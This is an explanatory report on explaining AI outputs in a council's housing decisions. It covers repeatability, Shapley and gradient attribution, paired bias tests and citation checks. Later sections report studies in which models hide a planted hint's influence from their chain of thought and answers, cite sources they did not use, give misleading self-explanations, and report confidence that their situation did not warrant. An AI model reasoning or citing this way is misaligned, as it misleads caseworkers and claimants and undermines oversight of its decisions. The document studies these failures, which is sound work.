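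The slowdown from making outputs exactly repeatable is shrinking quickly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. A public body could reasonably accept that delay for decisions about people's homes. It might not need to slow down every request, because *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another system whose overhead depends on the share of requests that need exact repetition. The council could turn repeatability on for case files and leave it off for newsletters.

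But only the organisation that runs the model can install such a fix, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports that current serving systems do not provide reproducibility in practice. A council could produce repeatable letters if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, but if it connects to a commercial model, it depends on the company to offer reproducibility.

If the same input always produced the same letter, an auditor could confirm that a stored input had produced a stored letter. Someone testing an explanation could also remove a page from the file and know that any change in the letter was not due to chance. But the council could reproduce a letter exactly and still not know why the model wrote it.

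### When general knowledge is enough

One could reasonably object that a council doesn't need to explain single outputs if it knows how the tool generally behaves. The US law firm Debevoise defends a version of this view in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025). It compares a model with the immune system, because a doctor can treat an infection without tracing what every cell did. The firm distinguishes "model explainability", an account of the inner mechanism, from "rationale explainability", which identifies the main factors behind a decision. US credit law requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, and Debevoise argues that no one needs an account of the full mechanism as well.

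This is right about the mechanism, since no claimant wants an account of 300 trillion operations. But rationale explainability is a form of output explanation, and Debevoise assumes that it is available. Its example is a CV-screening tool that can list the two factors that weighed most heavily. For a language model, those factors are missing, and the firm warns that the model's own account would almost certainly be inaccurate. Other techniques may recover the factors, but this has to be shown for each technique.

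A more ambitious version of the objection relies on error rates and known tendencies instead of factors. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) provides a good test of it. Priest had language models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Priest told the models to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complainant should get.

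In the confirmatory test, the share of complaints that received money never differed by more than half a percentage point between the groups compared. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed the facts, but decisions still differed among those in which neither of two checking models found a material change.

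An auditor could fairly conclude from this that writing style does little harm to any group, but a complainant would learn only that wording sometimes matters, not whether it had mattered in her case. Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision. For one model, this cut the gap linked to education by 94% and the gap linked to class by 87%, but it did not make individual decisions more stable. A public body could therefore improve its fairness statistics without solving the problem for individual complainants.

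Knowing how a tool generally behaves can come close to explaining an individual case when the tendency is very strong. Suppose the council found that its tool left out hospital letters in 98% of test files, but in only 3% after staff removed the instruction to avoid medical detail. That instruction would then be a good explanation for the omission in the claimant's summary, even if nobody had studied that particular run. If the tool left out the letters in 6% of files whatever its instructions, that rate would explain very little about her summary.

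Whether such figures are enough depends on who needs them. They are mostly enough for an auditor, provided the council keeps its tests up to date. An auditor who knows that 6% of summaries omit important medical evidence can demand a second check on every file that contains a hospital letter. When elected members or the public are deciding whether the council should use the tool, an error rate is more useful than an explanation of one letter, which may be unusual.

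The 6% figure might persuade the claimant to ask for a review, but only a comparison of the summary with her file would show that the summary left out the hospital letter. That comparison would be enough to correct the mistake, even if nobody learned why the model made it. To contest the words "without good reason", however, she needs to know what they are based on.

A court might consider the tool's error rates when assessing whether the council acted reasonably in relying on it. But error rates would not satisfy a duty to give reasons, because the accuracy of other people's summaries is not a reason to refuse this claimant. Nor would they satisfy the GDPR's right to an explanation, where it applies, because that right concerns how the system used the person's own data.

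## Can an output be traced to its inputs, its sources or the training data?

The words "without good reason" might come from the claimant's file, a policy document the system retrieved, or an association the model learned in training. Attribution means estimating how much each of these origins contributed to an output. The council can test the first possibility itself just by running the model again, and it can partly check the second. It can examine the third only if the developer has released the training data, and even then the results would be hard to interpret.

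### Removing parts of the input

The simplest method is to take something out of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. If the drafts stop citing missed appointments once someone removes the staff note on page 41, the note affected them. This works through an API, without access to the model's weights or training data. But the effect of removing one page depends on which other pages remain.

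Shapley values get round this by averaging over every combination. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are segments of the input, and segment i receives the share

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n segments, S is a group of segments that does not include i, and v(S) is the quantity to explain when the model is given only that group. The term in square brackets is the change in that quantity when i is added to the group. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over every possible order of adding the segments one at a time.

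Suppose the claimant's letter had also refused support because her income was too high for her area. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that her file has only three segments: an income statement, a note of where she lives, and the hospital letter. Let v be the probability that the draft contains this refusal sentence.

| What the model sees | v |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or any segments except the income statement | 0.1 |
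| The income statement without the residence note | 0.5 |
| The income statement and the residence note | 0.9 |

Adding the hospital letter changes none of these values. In three of the six possible orders, the income statement comes before the residence note and raises the probability by 0.4. In the other three, it comes after the note and raises the probability by 0.8. The residence note adds 0.4 if the income statement is already there and nothing if it is not.

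$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \frac{3(0.4) + 3(0.8)}{6} = 0.6 \qquad \phi_{\text{residence}} = \frac{3(0.4) + 3(0)}{6} = 0.2 \qquad \phi_{\text{hospital}} = 0$$

The shares add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, lists this property, called efficiency, among four that only the Shapley value satisfies together. Under the other three, a segment that never changes anything gets a share of zero (the dummy axiom), segments that contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), and the shares for a sum of two quantities are the sums of their separate shares (linearity). Removing one segment at a time from the full file doesn't guarantee that the shares add up to the whole rise. Here it would give the income statement 0.8 and the residence note 0.4, which together exceed the rise of 0.8.

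Shapley values are easy to misread, though. Removing the residence note, which has a share of 0.2, would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, not to 0.7, because the share is an average over several incomplete files, most of which no caseworker would ever have loaded. The meaning of a zero depends on the sentence being explained. The hospital letter's zero is harmless here, since a hospital stay has no bearing on whether someone earns too much. If the letter also had a share of zero in the sentence about missed appointments, that would be evidence that the draft ignored the one document that should have counted.

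### Why this is hard with a real file

The number of groups doubles with each extra segment, so three segments need eight evaluations and five need 32. *Shapley in Context* (2026) describes five segments as feasible for the risk disclosures of large American companies, which average about 13.5 pages under five headings. If each page of the claimant's file were a segment, the calculation would take more than a quintillion evaluations. Testers can group the text into larger units instead. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) groups the text of requests for computer code this way, and in one example two segments received more than 78% of the total. The council could treat each document as one segment, then divide only those that turn out to matter.

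Testers can also estimate the shares from a sample of groups. LIME, a method from 2016, hides random parts of the input, records what the model does each time, and fits a much simpler model to the results. Atakishiyev and colleagues write its goal as

$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\;\; L(f, g; N_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here f is the language model and g is the simple model that approximates it, for example by giving each document a weight. L measures how badly g approximates f on N_x, a set of inputs close to the original. Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. KernelSHAP works similarly but estimates Shapley values. It samples mostly very small and very large groups of segments, because these show the effect of a single segment most clearly.

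A second problem, which sampling does not solve, is that evidence in a real file overlaps. Suppose the claimant's bank statements show the same income as the income statement, and the model needs only one of them. Removing only one would change nothing, so a simple removal test would give neither any credit. Shapley values do better, but they split the credit, and the income statement, the bank statements and the residence note would each receive about 0.27. A reader might conclude that where the claimant lives mattered as much as what she earns, when the only change is that her income now appears twice.

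Someone also has to decide what v measures. Any exact letter is very unlikely, so v has to cover a set of drafts, such as all those that give income as a ground. The tester could instead keep the letter fixed and measure how probable its words would be with parts of the file missing. But the earlier words of the letter would make a mention of appointments likely even without the staff note, so the note would look less important than it was. Fixing the letter also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Without them, the council would have to count drafts, and 100 runs for each of eight groups of inputs makes 800 runs to explain one sentence.

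Removing a document can also change the kind of response the model gives. Without an income statement, the model might generate a request for one instead of an assessment of the claim. The test would then measure the effect of an incomplete file, which doesn't quite answer the claimant's question.

### Gradients and attention

Anyone who holds the model's weights can avoid most of these repeated runs by computing gradients. A gradient measures how much an output score would change if one input number changed very slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every token. But a gradient can be misleading because it reflects only a slight change. If the score for refusal rises with income up to £30,000 and then stays flat, the gradient for someone earning £40,000 is zero, even though her income is the reason for the refusal.

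Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, address this by starting from a neutral baseline x′, such as blank tokens, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input x:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the output score, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up to the difference in score between the baseline and the real input, much as Shapley values add up to the total. In the income example, the path crosses the range where income still mattered. But with text, most points on the path don't correspond to any word, because no word lies halfway between "hospital" and a blank. The choice of baseline also affects the result, and no baseline is neutral for every question.

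These methods have been little tested on the models that councils use. All five feature-attribution studies that Atakishiyev and colleagues present as representative used BERT or its close relatives, which are mainly for analysing text, not writing letters. A convincing heat map is also weak evidence that a method works. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, and some popular methods still produced almost the same heat maps, which showed that those maps depended little on what the classifiers had learned.

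Attention weights are hard to use as an explanation, even though they are shares that add up to one and the model uses them to compute its output. A large model has many sets of them. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 attention heads in each, so it computes 16,128 separate tables of weights for every text. A high weight at the position of "hospital" also need not mean that the model relied on that word, because after the first few layers the numbers there also carry information from the words around it. A high weight can even fall on a token that contributes very little, because the result depends on the contents of V as well as the weights.

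Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using networks older and smaller than today's generative models. They could often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that such alternatives don't prove the original weights are uninformative. In light of both papers, attention weights are a clue that needs testing by other means. An agency should not show a claimant an attention heat map as the reason her letter says what it does.

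### Changing a fact and running the file again

The most useful test for the claimant is often a narrower one, which checks whether changing one fact would have changed the letter. Staff could add a sentence to the appointment notes saying that she was in hospital on the first date, then run both versions of the file 100 times each. If 70 of the original drafts cited missed appointments and only 15 of the changed drafts did, the council would have good evidence that the missing information mattered. The test needs only an API and a record of the full input, and it comes close to what the EU's top court suggested for credit profiles. It is quite different from asking the model what would have changed its answer.

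Letters vary between runs even when nothing is changed, so the council should also compare repeated runs of the original in the same way and see how often the outcome differs.

Staff can also use paired cases to test for discrimination. They prepare two versions of a file that differ only in a protected trait, such as sex or ethnicity, and compare the model's outputs. Economists have long tested employers this way. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious CVs with typically white American names drew 50% more replies than similar ones with typically Black names. Priest's rewritten consumer complaints use the same method but vary writing style instead of names.

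Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics applied it in 2025 to a task much like the council's. Rickman swapped the gender in case notes on 617 people who received adult social care from a London council, and had several language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women whose notes were otherwise identical, whereas Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable difference. Both models are old now, but the contrast shows that a clean result for one model is little evidence about another.

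A council can do the arithmetic itself. Suppose it runs 500 pairs and the outcome differs in 30, with 22 going against the woman and 8 against the man. If sex made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.6% of the time. That would justify an investigation. With only six differing pairs, even a five-to-one split could easily be chance.

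Some traits are much harder to change in a file than a name. A disabled claimant's file mentions treatment, adaptations and benefits, and removing them would make it a different case. Finding no difference when names are swapped also doesn't rule out an effect through postcodes, schools or gaps in employment. Paired tests describe the tool's behaviour across many files, so a claimant who wants to know whether her sex affected her own letter would need the council to swap it in her file and run that file many times.

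### Citations and the sources behind them

The sources named in an output are not necessarily the ones the model used. In a typical system with retrieval, software places numbered passages in the model's input and instructs the model to cite them. The model generates the marker "[3]" in the same way as any other token, and nothing guarantees that it matches the passage that shaped the sentence. Some products provide citations that point to the exact characters in a document, which makes the passage easier to find but does not show that the model relied on it.

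A reader has to ask separately whether the cited passage supports the statement and whether the model used the passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws this distinction and calls it post-rationalization when a model arrives at an answer without regard to the documents and then finds a document that fits it.

Many citations do not even support the claims they follow. Invented links, once the best-known fault, are now fairly rare. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed conversations donated by users, along with controlled tests, and found that 1–2% of cited links were invented. But the citation right after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer did not cite. At least 15–20% of all claims had no support in anything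 the researchers could trace.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required many web searches. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of cases in which the page supported the specific claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. More searching lowered this share, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, when the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

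Strict scoring probably lowered these figures somewhat. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and uncertain cases counted as failures. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis with a better result, in which one claim in nine lacked support in the sources that Google's summaries cited. All of these figures concern the open web. A caseworker who sees "page 41" after a sentence is better placed, because she can check that page. The results are a strong argument for requiring her to check it before she signs.

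### Did the model use the document it cited?

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether a model cites the sources it used. They asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three other models, trained with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

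After the edit, the cartoon summary contained words that supported the answer, so citing it had some basis, and Khan and Bhuyan go a little too far in calling these citations unfaithful. The test does show that a few matching words can decide which document a model cites, even when a much better one is available. The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models use retrieved passages when they answer. They replaced a date or number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false value has used the passages, and one that gives the original value has relied on its memory. Six small open models relied on memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify. In the four larger models, nearly all of the answers from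 memory still carried a citation.

The rate depends on how believable the false value is. For one seven-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the false dates were two to five years from the true ones and 16.3% when they were more than a century away. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model gave both the false value and the true one, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. If more capable models do this more often, the test will become harder to run on them.

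Most automated citation checks test only whether the passage supports the claim, and Abbas and colleagues found that such software did no better than chance at distinguishing answers from memory from answers based on the passage. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That would defeat the check in ordinary use, but it can't fully explain their result. Their edits had removed the original value from the passages, so the cited text contradicted the answer and the software should have detected the mismatch. Three other checking programs did no better, so part of the problem seems to be that these programs miss a wrong date.

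Context attribution methods test directly whether a model used the retrieved text. ContextCite, one of the best known, hides random parts of that text, measures how the probability of a statement changes, and fits a simple model to the results, much as LIME does. Abbas and colleagues scored how well such methods distinguish use of the retrieved text from reliance on the model's memory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it with. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. Those scores are probably low because the same fact often appears in another passage or in the model's memory.

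Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the documents worked better, at about 0.79 on average. But this comparison mostly detects whether the model could already supply the fact without the documents. Of 220 answers that one model could also have given without any documents, 191 still followed the edited passages. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on. All of these methods need token probabilities, so a council would usually have to run an open-weight model to use them. Searching for the passage that most resembles the output takes less computation, but *TokenShapley* (2025) found that, on news articles, such searches were poor at identifying the text that had influenced the answer.

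These results are less discouraging for the facts in the housing letter, because a model cannot produce the date of this claimant's appointment from memory if the date is not in its training data. In Abbas and colleagues' test, the model answered from memory in 2.9% of cases when it could not produce the fact unaided, and in 13.2% when it could. The greater risk is in the law and policy, where a model may reproduce a general rule about missed appointments from its training data and cite the council's own policy for it. The council can check for this by changing "two missed appointments" to "four" in the retrieved policy and seeing whether the drafts change to match.

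### Tracing an output to the training data

The association between missed appointments and unreliability, if the model has one, came from training. In principle, a developer could find the responsible documents by removing each in turn, retraining the model and comparing the letters. Nobody can afford this for a large model, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula:

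$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output to explain, and θ* is the set of trained weights. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The two gradients show how the weights would need to change to predict each text better. If they point in similar directions, learning from z also made z′ more likely, and z receives a high score. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the trained weights, and the formula uses it to estimate how far the weights would have moved.

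The formula assumes that training stopped where the loss was lowest, a point large models rarely reach. H is also too big to compute, so every practical method approximates it. Anyone doing the calculation needs both the model's weights and its training data.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores pick out the right texts. They trained small models twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For outputs that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it, compared with at most 35% for facts.

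The sentences that scored highest for a fact were often related to it but uninformative. In one experiment on facts such as Paris being the capital of France, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two places, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered the models' accuracy by less than four percentage points, which suggests that many facts do not depend on particular sentences. An attitude to missed appointments would depend on them even less. These models were very small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so larger ones may behave differently. But Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where the documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases.

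Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing the data or giving it more weight. Checking the scores by retraining takes a lot of computing even in small experiments, and took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A court hearing expert evidence of this kind should therefore ask which other methods the expert tried.

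Researchers have had more success when they trace a general ability rather than a single output, or search a smaller dataset. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted an open training dataset into 576 combinations of topic and format, measured which ones supported a model's social reasoning, and checked the results by making the model unlearn the data in those combinations. This helps to explain the model in general, but not any single output. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports that the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in one of Ai2's open models to individual examples in the model's preference data, and tested fixes. Post-training data like this is far smaller than the web text used in pretraining, so there is much less to search.

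### Matching the text word for word

A search for identical wording is much faster than any influence calculation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's open models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarest (about 20 for a 400-token letter) and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance to the question and answer. The search is fast because the developers have sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary.

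The tool needs the full training data but not the model's weights. It can show that a phrase is not original, and sometimes where a factual claim appeared, but not that a document caused the output. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes, or even as supporting evidence. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire that "scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she found the connection intuitive. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's announcement of a later model, is less careful, promising "full traceability back to training data".

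A software developer's trial shows the gap between the two descriptions. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly gave Anthropic as his employer, and the tool matched stock phrases such as "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the" to documents that had nothing to do with him. "Without good reason" would probably also be matched to unrelated documents, because the phrase is common in legal writing.

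The tool also tends to find few matches in the part of an output that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching words were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in the decision itself, partly because decisions are short. The search also fails when text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in longer pieces of code was enough to stop the tool from finding the true source.

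### Images

With a diffusion model, a tester can generate pictures with and without one word of the prompt, using the same starting noise, and compare them. The service only has to let the user set the noise. If the model's weights are open, software can also use attention to map each word of the prompt to regions of the picture, but these maps need the same caution as attention in text.

Word-for-word matching has no exact equivalent for pictures, so researchers look for near-copies. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues searched the output of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, for copies of its 350,000 most frequently repeated training images and found about a hundred. A close copy is good evidence of where a generated picture came from, but most generated pictures have no such copy, and for those the search cannot show which of the millions of training images shaped them.

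Councils are more likely to encounter images as inputs, since many files contain scans. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* calculates Shapley values for the words in a question and the pieces of an image together. If the claimant's hospital letter were a scan and this method attributed almost none of the summary to it, the council would have reason to suspect that the model had barely used the letter.

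## Can the model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

The easiest way for the caseworker to find out why the draft contains "without good reason" is to ask the model. She can type the question under the letter and get a fluent answer within seconds. How much she should trust the answer depends partly on what kind of explanation it is.

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the letter's wording and conclusion.

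An explanation written after the letter cannot have affected it. When the caseworker asks why, the model starts a new calculation from the file, the letter and her question, and generates a likely reply. She would probably get an equally fluent reply if she pasted in a colleague's letter and asked the model why it had written that letter.

A self-stated counterfactual is the model's claim about what it would have written from different input, such as "If the notes had recorded her hospital stay, the draft would have recommended support." The council can check this claim directly by changing the notes and running the file again.

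### The hint experiment

There is no readable record of a model's true reasons to check its explanation against, so researchers plant a reason themselves and look for it in the explanation. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

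Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large hint experiment on 12 reasoning models, using 498 exam questions with four options each. For each model and question, the test works like this:

1. The model answers the question, and the software stores the answer and the chain of thought.
2. The software picks one of the wrong options at random, say C, and adds a hint that points to it. One hint reports that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The model then answers again.
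3. If the answer changes to C, the hint counts as having influenced it. The test ignores all other cases.
4. Another model reads the new chain of thought and judges whether the reasoning openly depends on the hint. If so, the chain counts as faithful.

A chain fails if, for example, it works through some chemistry, arrives at C and never mentions the professor.

The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. The kind of hint also mattered:

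| What the hint offered | Chains that openly relied on it |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% |

The first two kinds are the most likely to appear in a housing file. Files contain the opinions of senior staff, and a tool that redrafts a letter may have its previous draft in the input. A manager's note calling the claimant unreliable could push the draft towards refusal while the chain of thought covered only her appointments.

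Chen and colleagues, whose design Young follows, had found much lower rates in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that a chain is complete. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the hints were blunter and the judge applied a broader standard. The marking method alone can change the rate substantially. For one Qwen model, Young's main judge gave 68.3%, while a procedure that first searched for keywords gave 98.9%. A vendor's claim that its model is "90% faithful" would therefore mean little unless the reader knew which hints and marking scheme were used.

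The test can also be too harsh. Each model answered the original question only once, so some answers may have changed to C by chance. The chain of thought would then fail the test for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

Young also searched for keywords in the chains of thought and in the final answers. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains mentioned it and none of the answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, although a simpler explanation is that they were prompted to pick one option and short answers leave most things out. Either way, a caseworker who sees only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence.

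*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, which are artificial. One sign it describes is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. The council could try a version of this test by asking, in separate runs, whether the claimant had a good reason for missing her appointments and whether she lacked one. If the model answered yes both times, at least one of its arguments would be wrong, even if both sounded plausible.

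### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments confuse the two, because no short text could list everything that affected a calculation spread across a whole network. They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains failed.

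They then gave the chains that had failed the hint test two other tests, checking whether the model's answer changed when they replaced the chain with three dots, and whether it changed when they trained the model to forget a single step of the reasoning. Many of these chains passed one of the two tests, including more than half in some models.

But these tests measure whether the chain affected the answer, not whether it reports what else did. The manager's note might lead the model to generate a harsh chain about missed appointments, which might then lead to a refusal. The chain would be a real cause of the refusal but would leave out the note. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this pattern, in which part of a hint's influence on the answer passed through chains that didn't mention the hint.

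They also sampled 128 chains per question to see whether the hint would surface eventually. Their measure is the chance that at least one of k chains mentions it:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here n is the number of sampled chains whose answer moved to the hinted option, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and 𝔼 is the average over all questions. If 4 of 20 chains mention the hint, a single chain has a 20% chance of doing so, but a set of five has a 72% chance of including at least one that does. For one model, nearly 90% of sets of 16 included at least one chain that mentioned the professor's opinion. Sampling more chains made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers.

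A caseworker could generate several chains of thought for the same file and look for reasons that appear in only some of them. If a manager's opinion appeared in three of 16 chains, it would be worth investigating. However, those three chains would come from different runs than the one that produced the claimant's letter, so they would not prove that the opinion affected the letter.

### Explanations written after the answer

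An early study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the faithfulness of models' explanations of their own answers depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that people could not generally trust them.

The best evidence in their favour comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases. In their experiment, a model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two respects and guesses what the first model would answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

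$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the predictor's accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors and scores 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The law firm Debevoise therefore went too far when it warned that a model's own account would almost certainly be inaccurate.

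It is less clear that the explanations helped because the models had special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The average benefit ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% across the five model families with the models' own explanations, and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The models' own explanations did consistently better, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But the replacements provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it seems to come from general good sense about which facts matter in such cases.

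Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma about a car, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Anyone who read only the first explanation would have thought that sex was irrelevant.

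Such cases do not show that models mainly conceal social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common after a change in education or occupation, while a change in race or sex made little difference. Scores were lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%. Whether a claimant had a "good reason" is closer to a moral judgement than to a diagnosis, so the council should not expect a score as high as the one for diabetes. The main experiments also covered only yes-or-no answers about short descriptions of people. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to free text, such as a letter, is still an open problem.

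Models can also comment on their own condition, such as how confident they are in a summary. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such comments depend on the facts or on the wording the model is given. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. They had to rate their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing "processing strain" but did not make the task possible.

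The models' strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used this tool, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller falls. The soothing description lowered ratings even when the tool's response was neutral, and in two of the four models the effect persisted despite an instruction to ignore such wording. The experiment measured ratings of strain, and the effect on the reasons a model gives for a decision might be different. Still, a council has reason to distrust a sentence such as "I have verified this summary and am confident in it", especially if the system includes a step called "verification" that checks very little.

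### What would have changed the answer?

Self-stated counterfactuals, such as "You would have qualified with savings below £6,000", are attractive because a claimant could use them to decide what to dispute or when to apply again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such claims are true.

The study used three small prediction tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease. Each had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could put every case to each of seven models and map exactly where the model's answers changed. They then asked each model to alter a case so that its prediction would flip, and tested the altered case on the same model in a fresh conversation.

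When asked only for a change that would work, the models nearly always produced one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When asked for a change that would make a house count as expensive, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. This is like telling the claimant that she would qualify if she had no income or savings.

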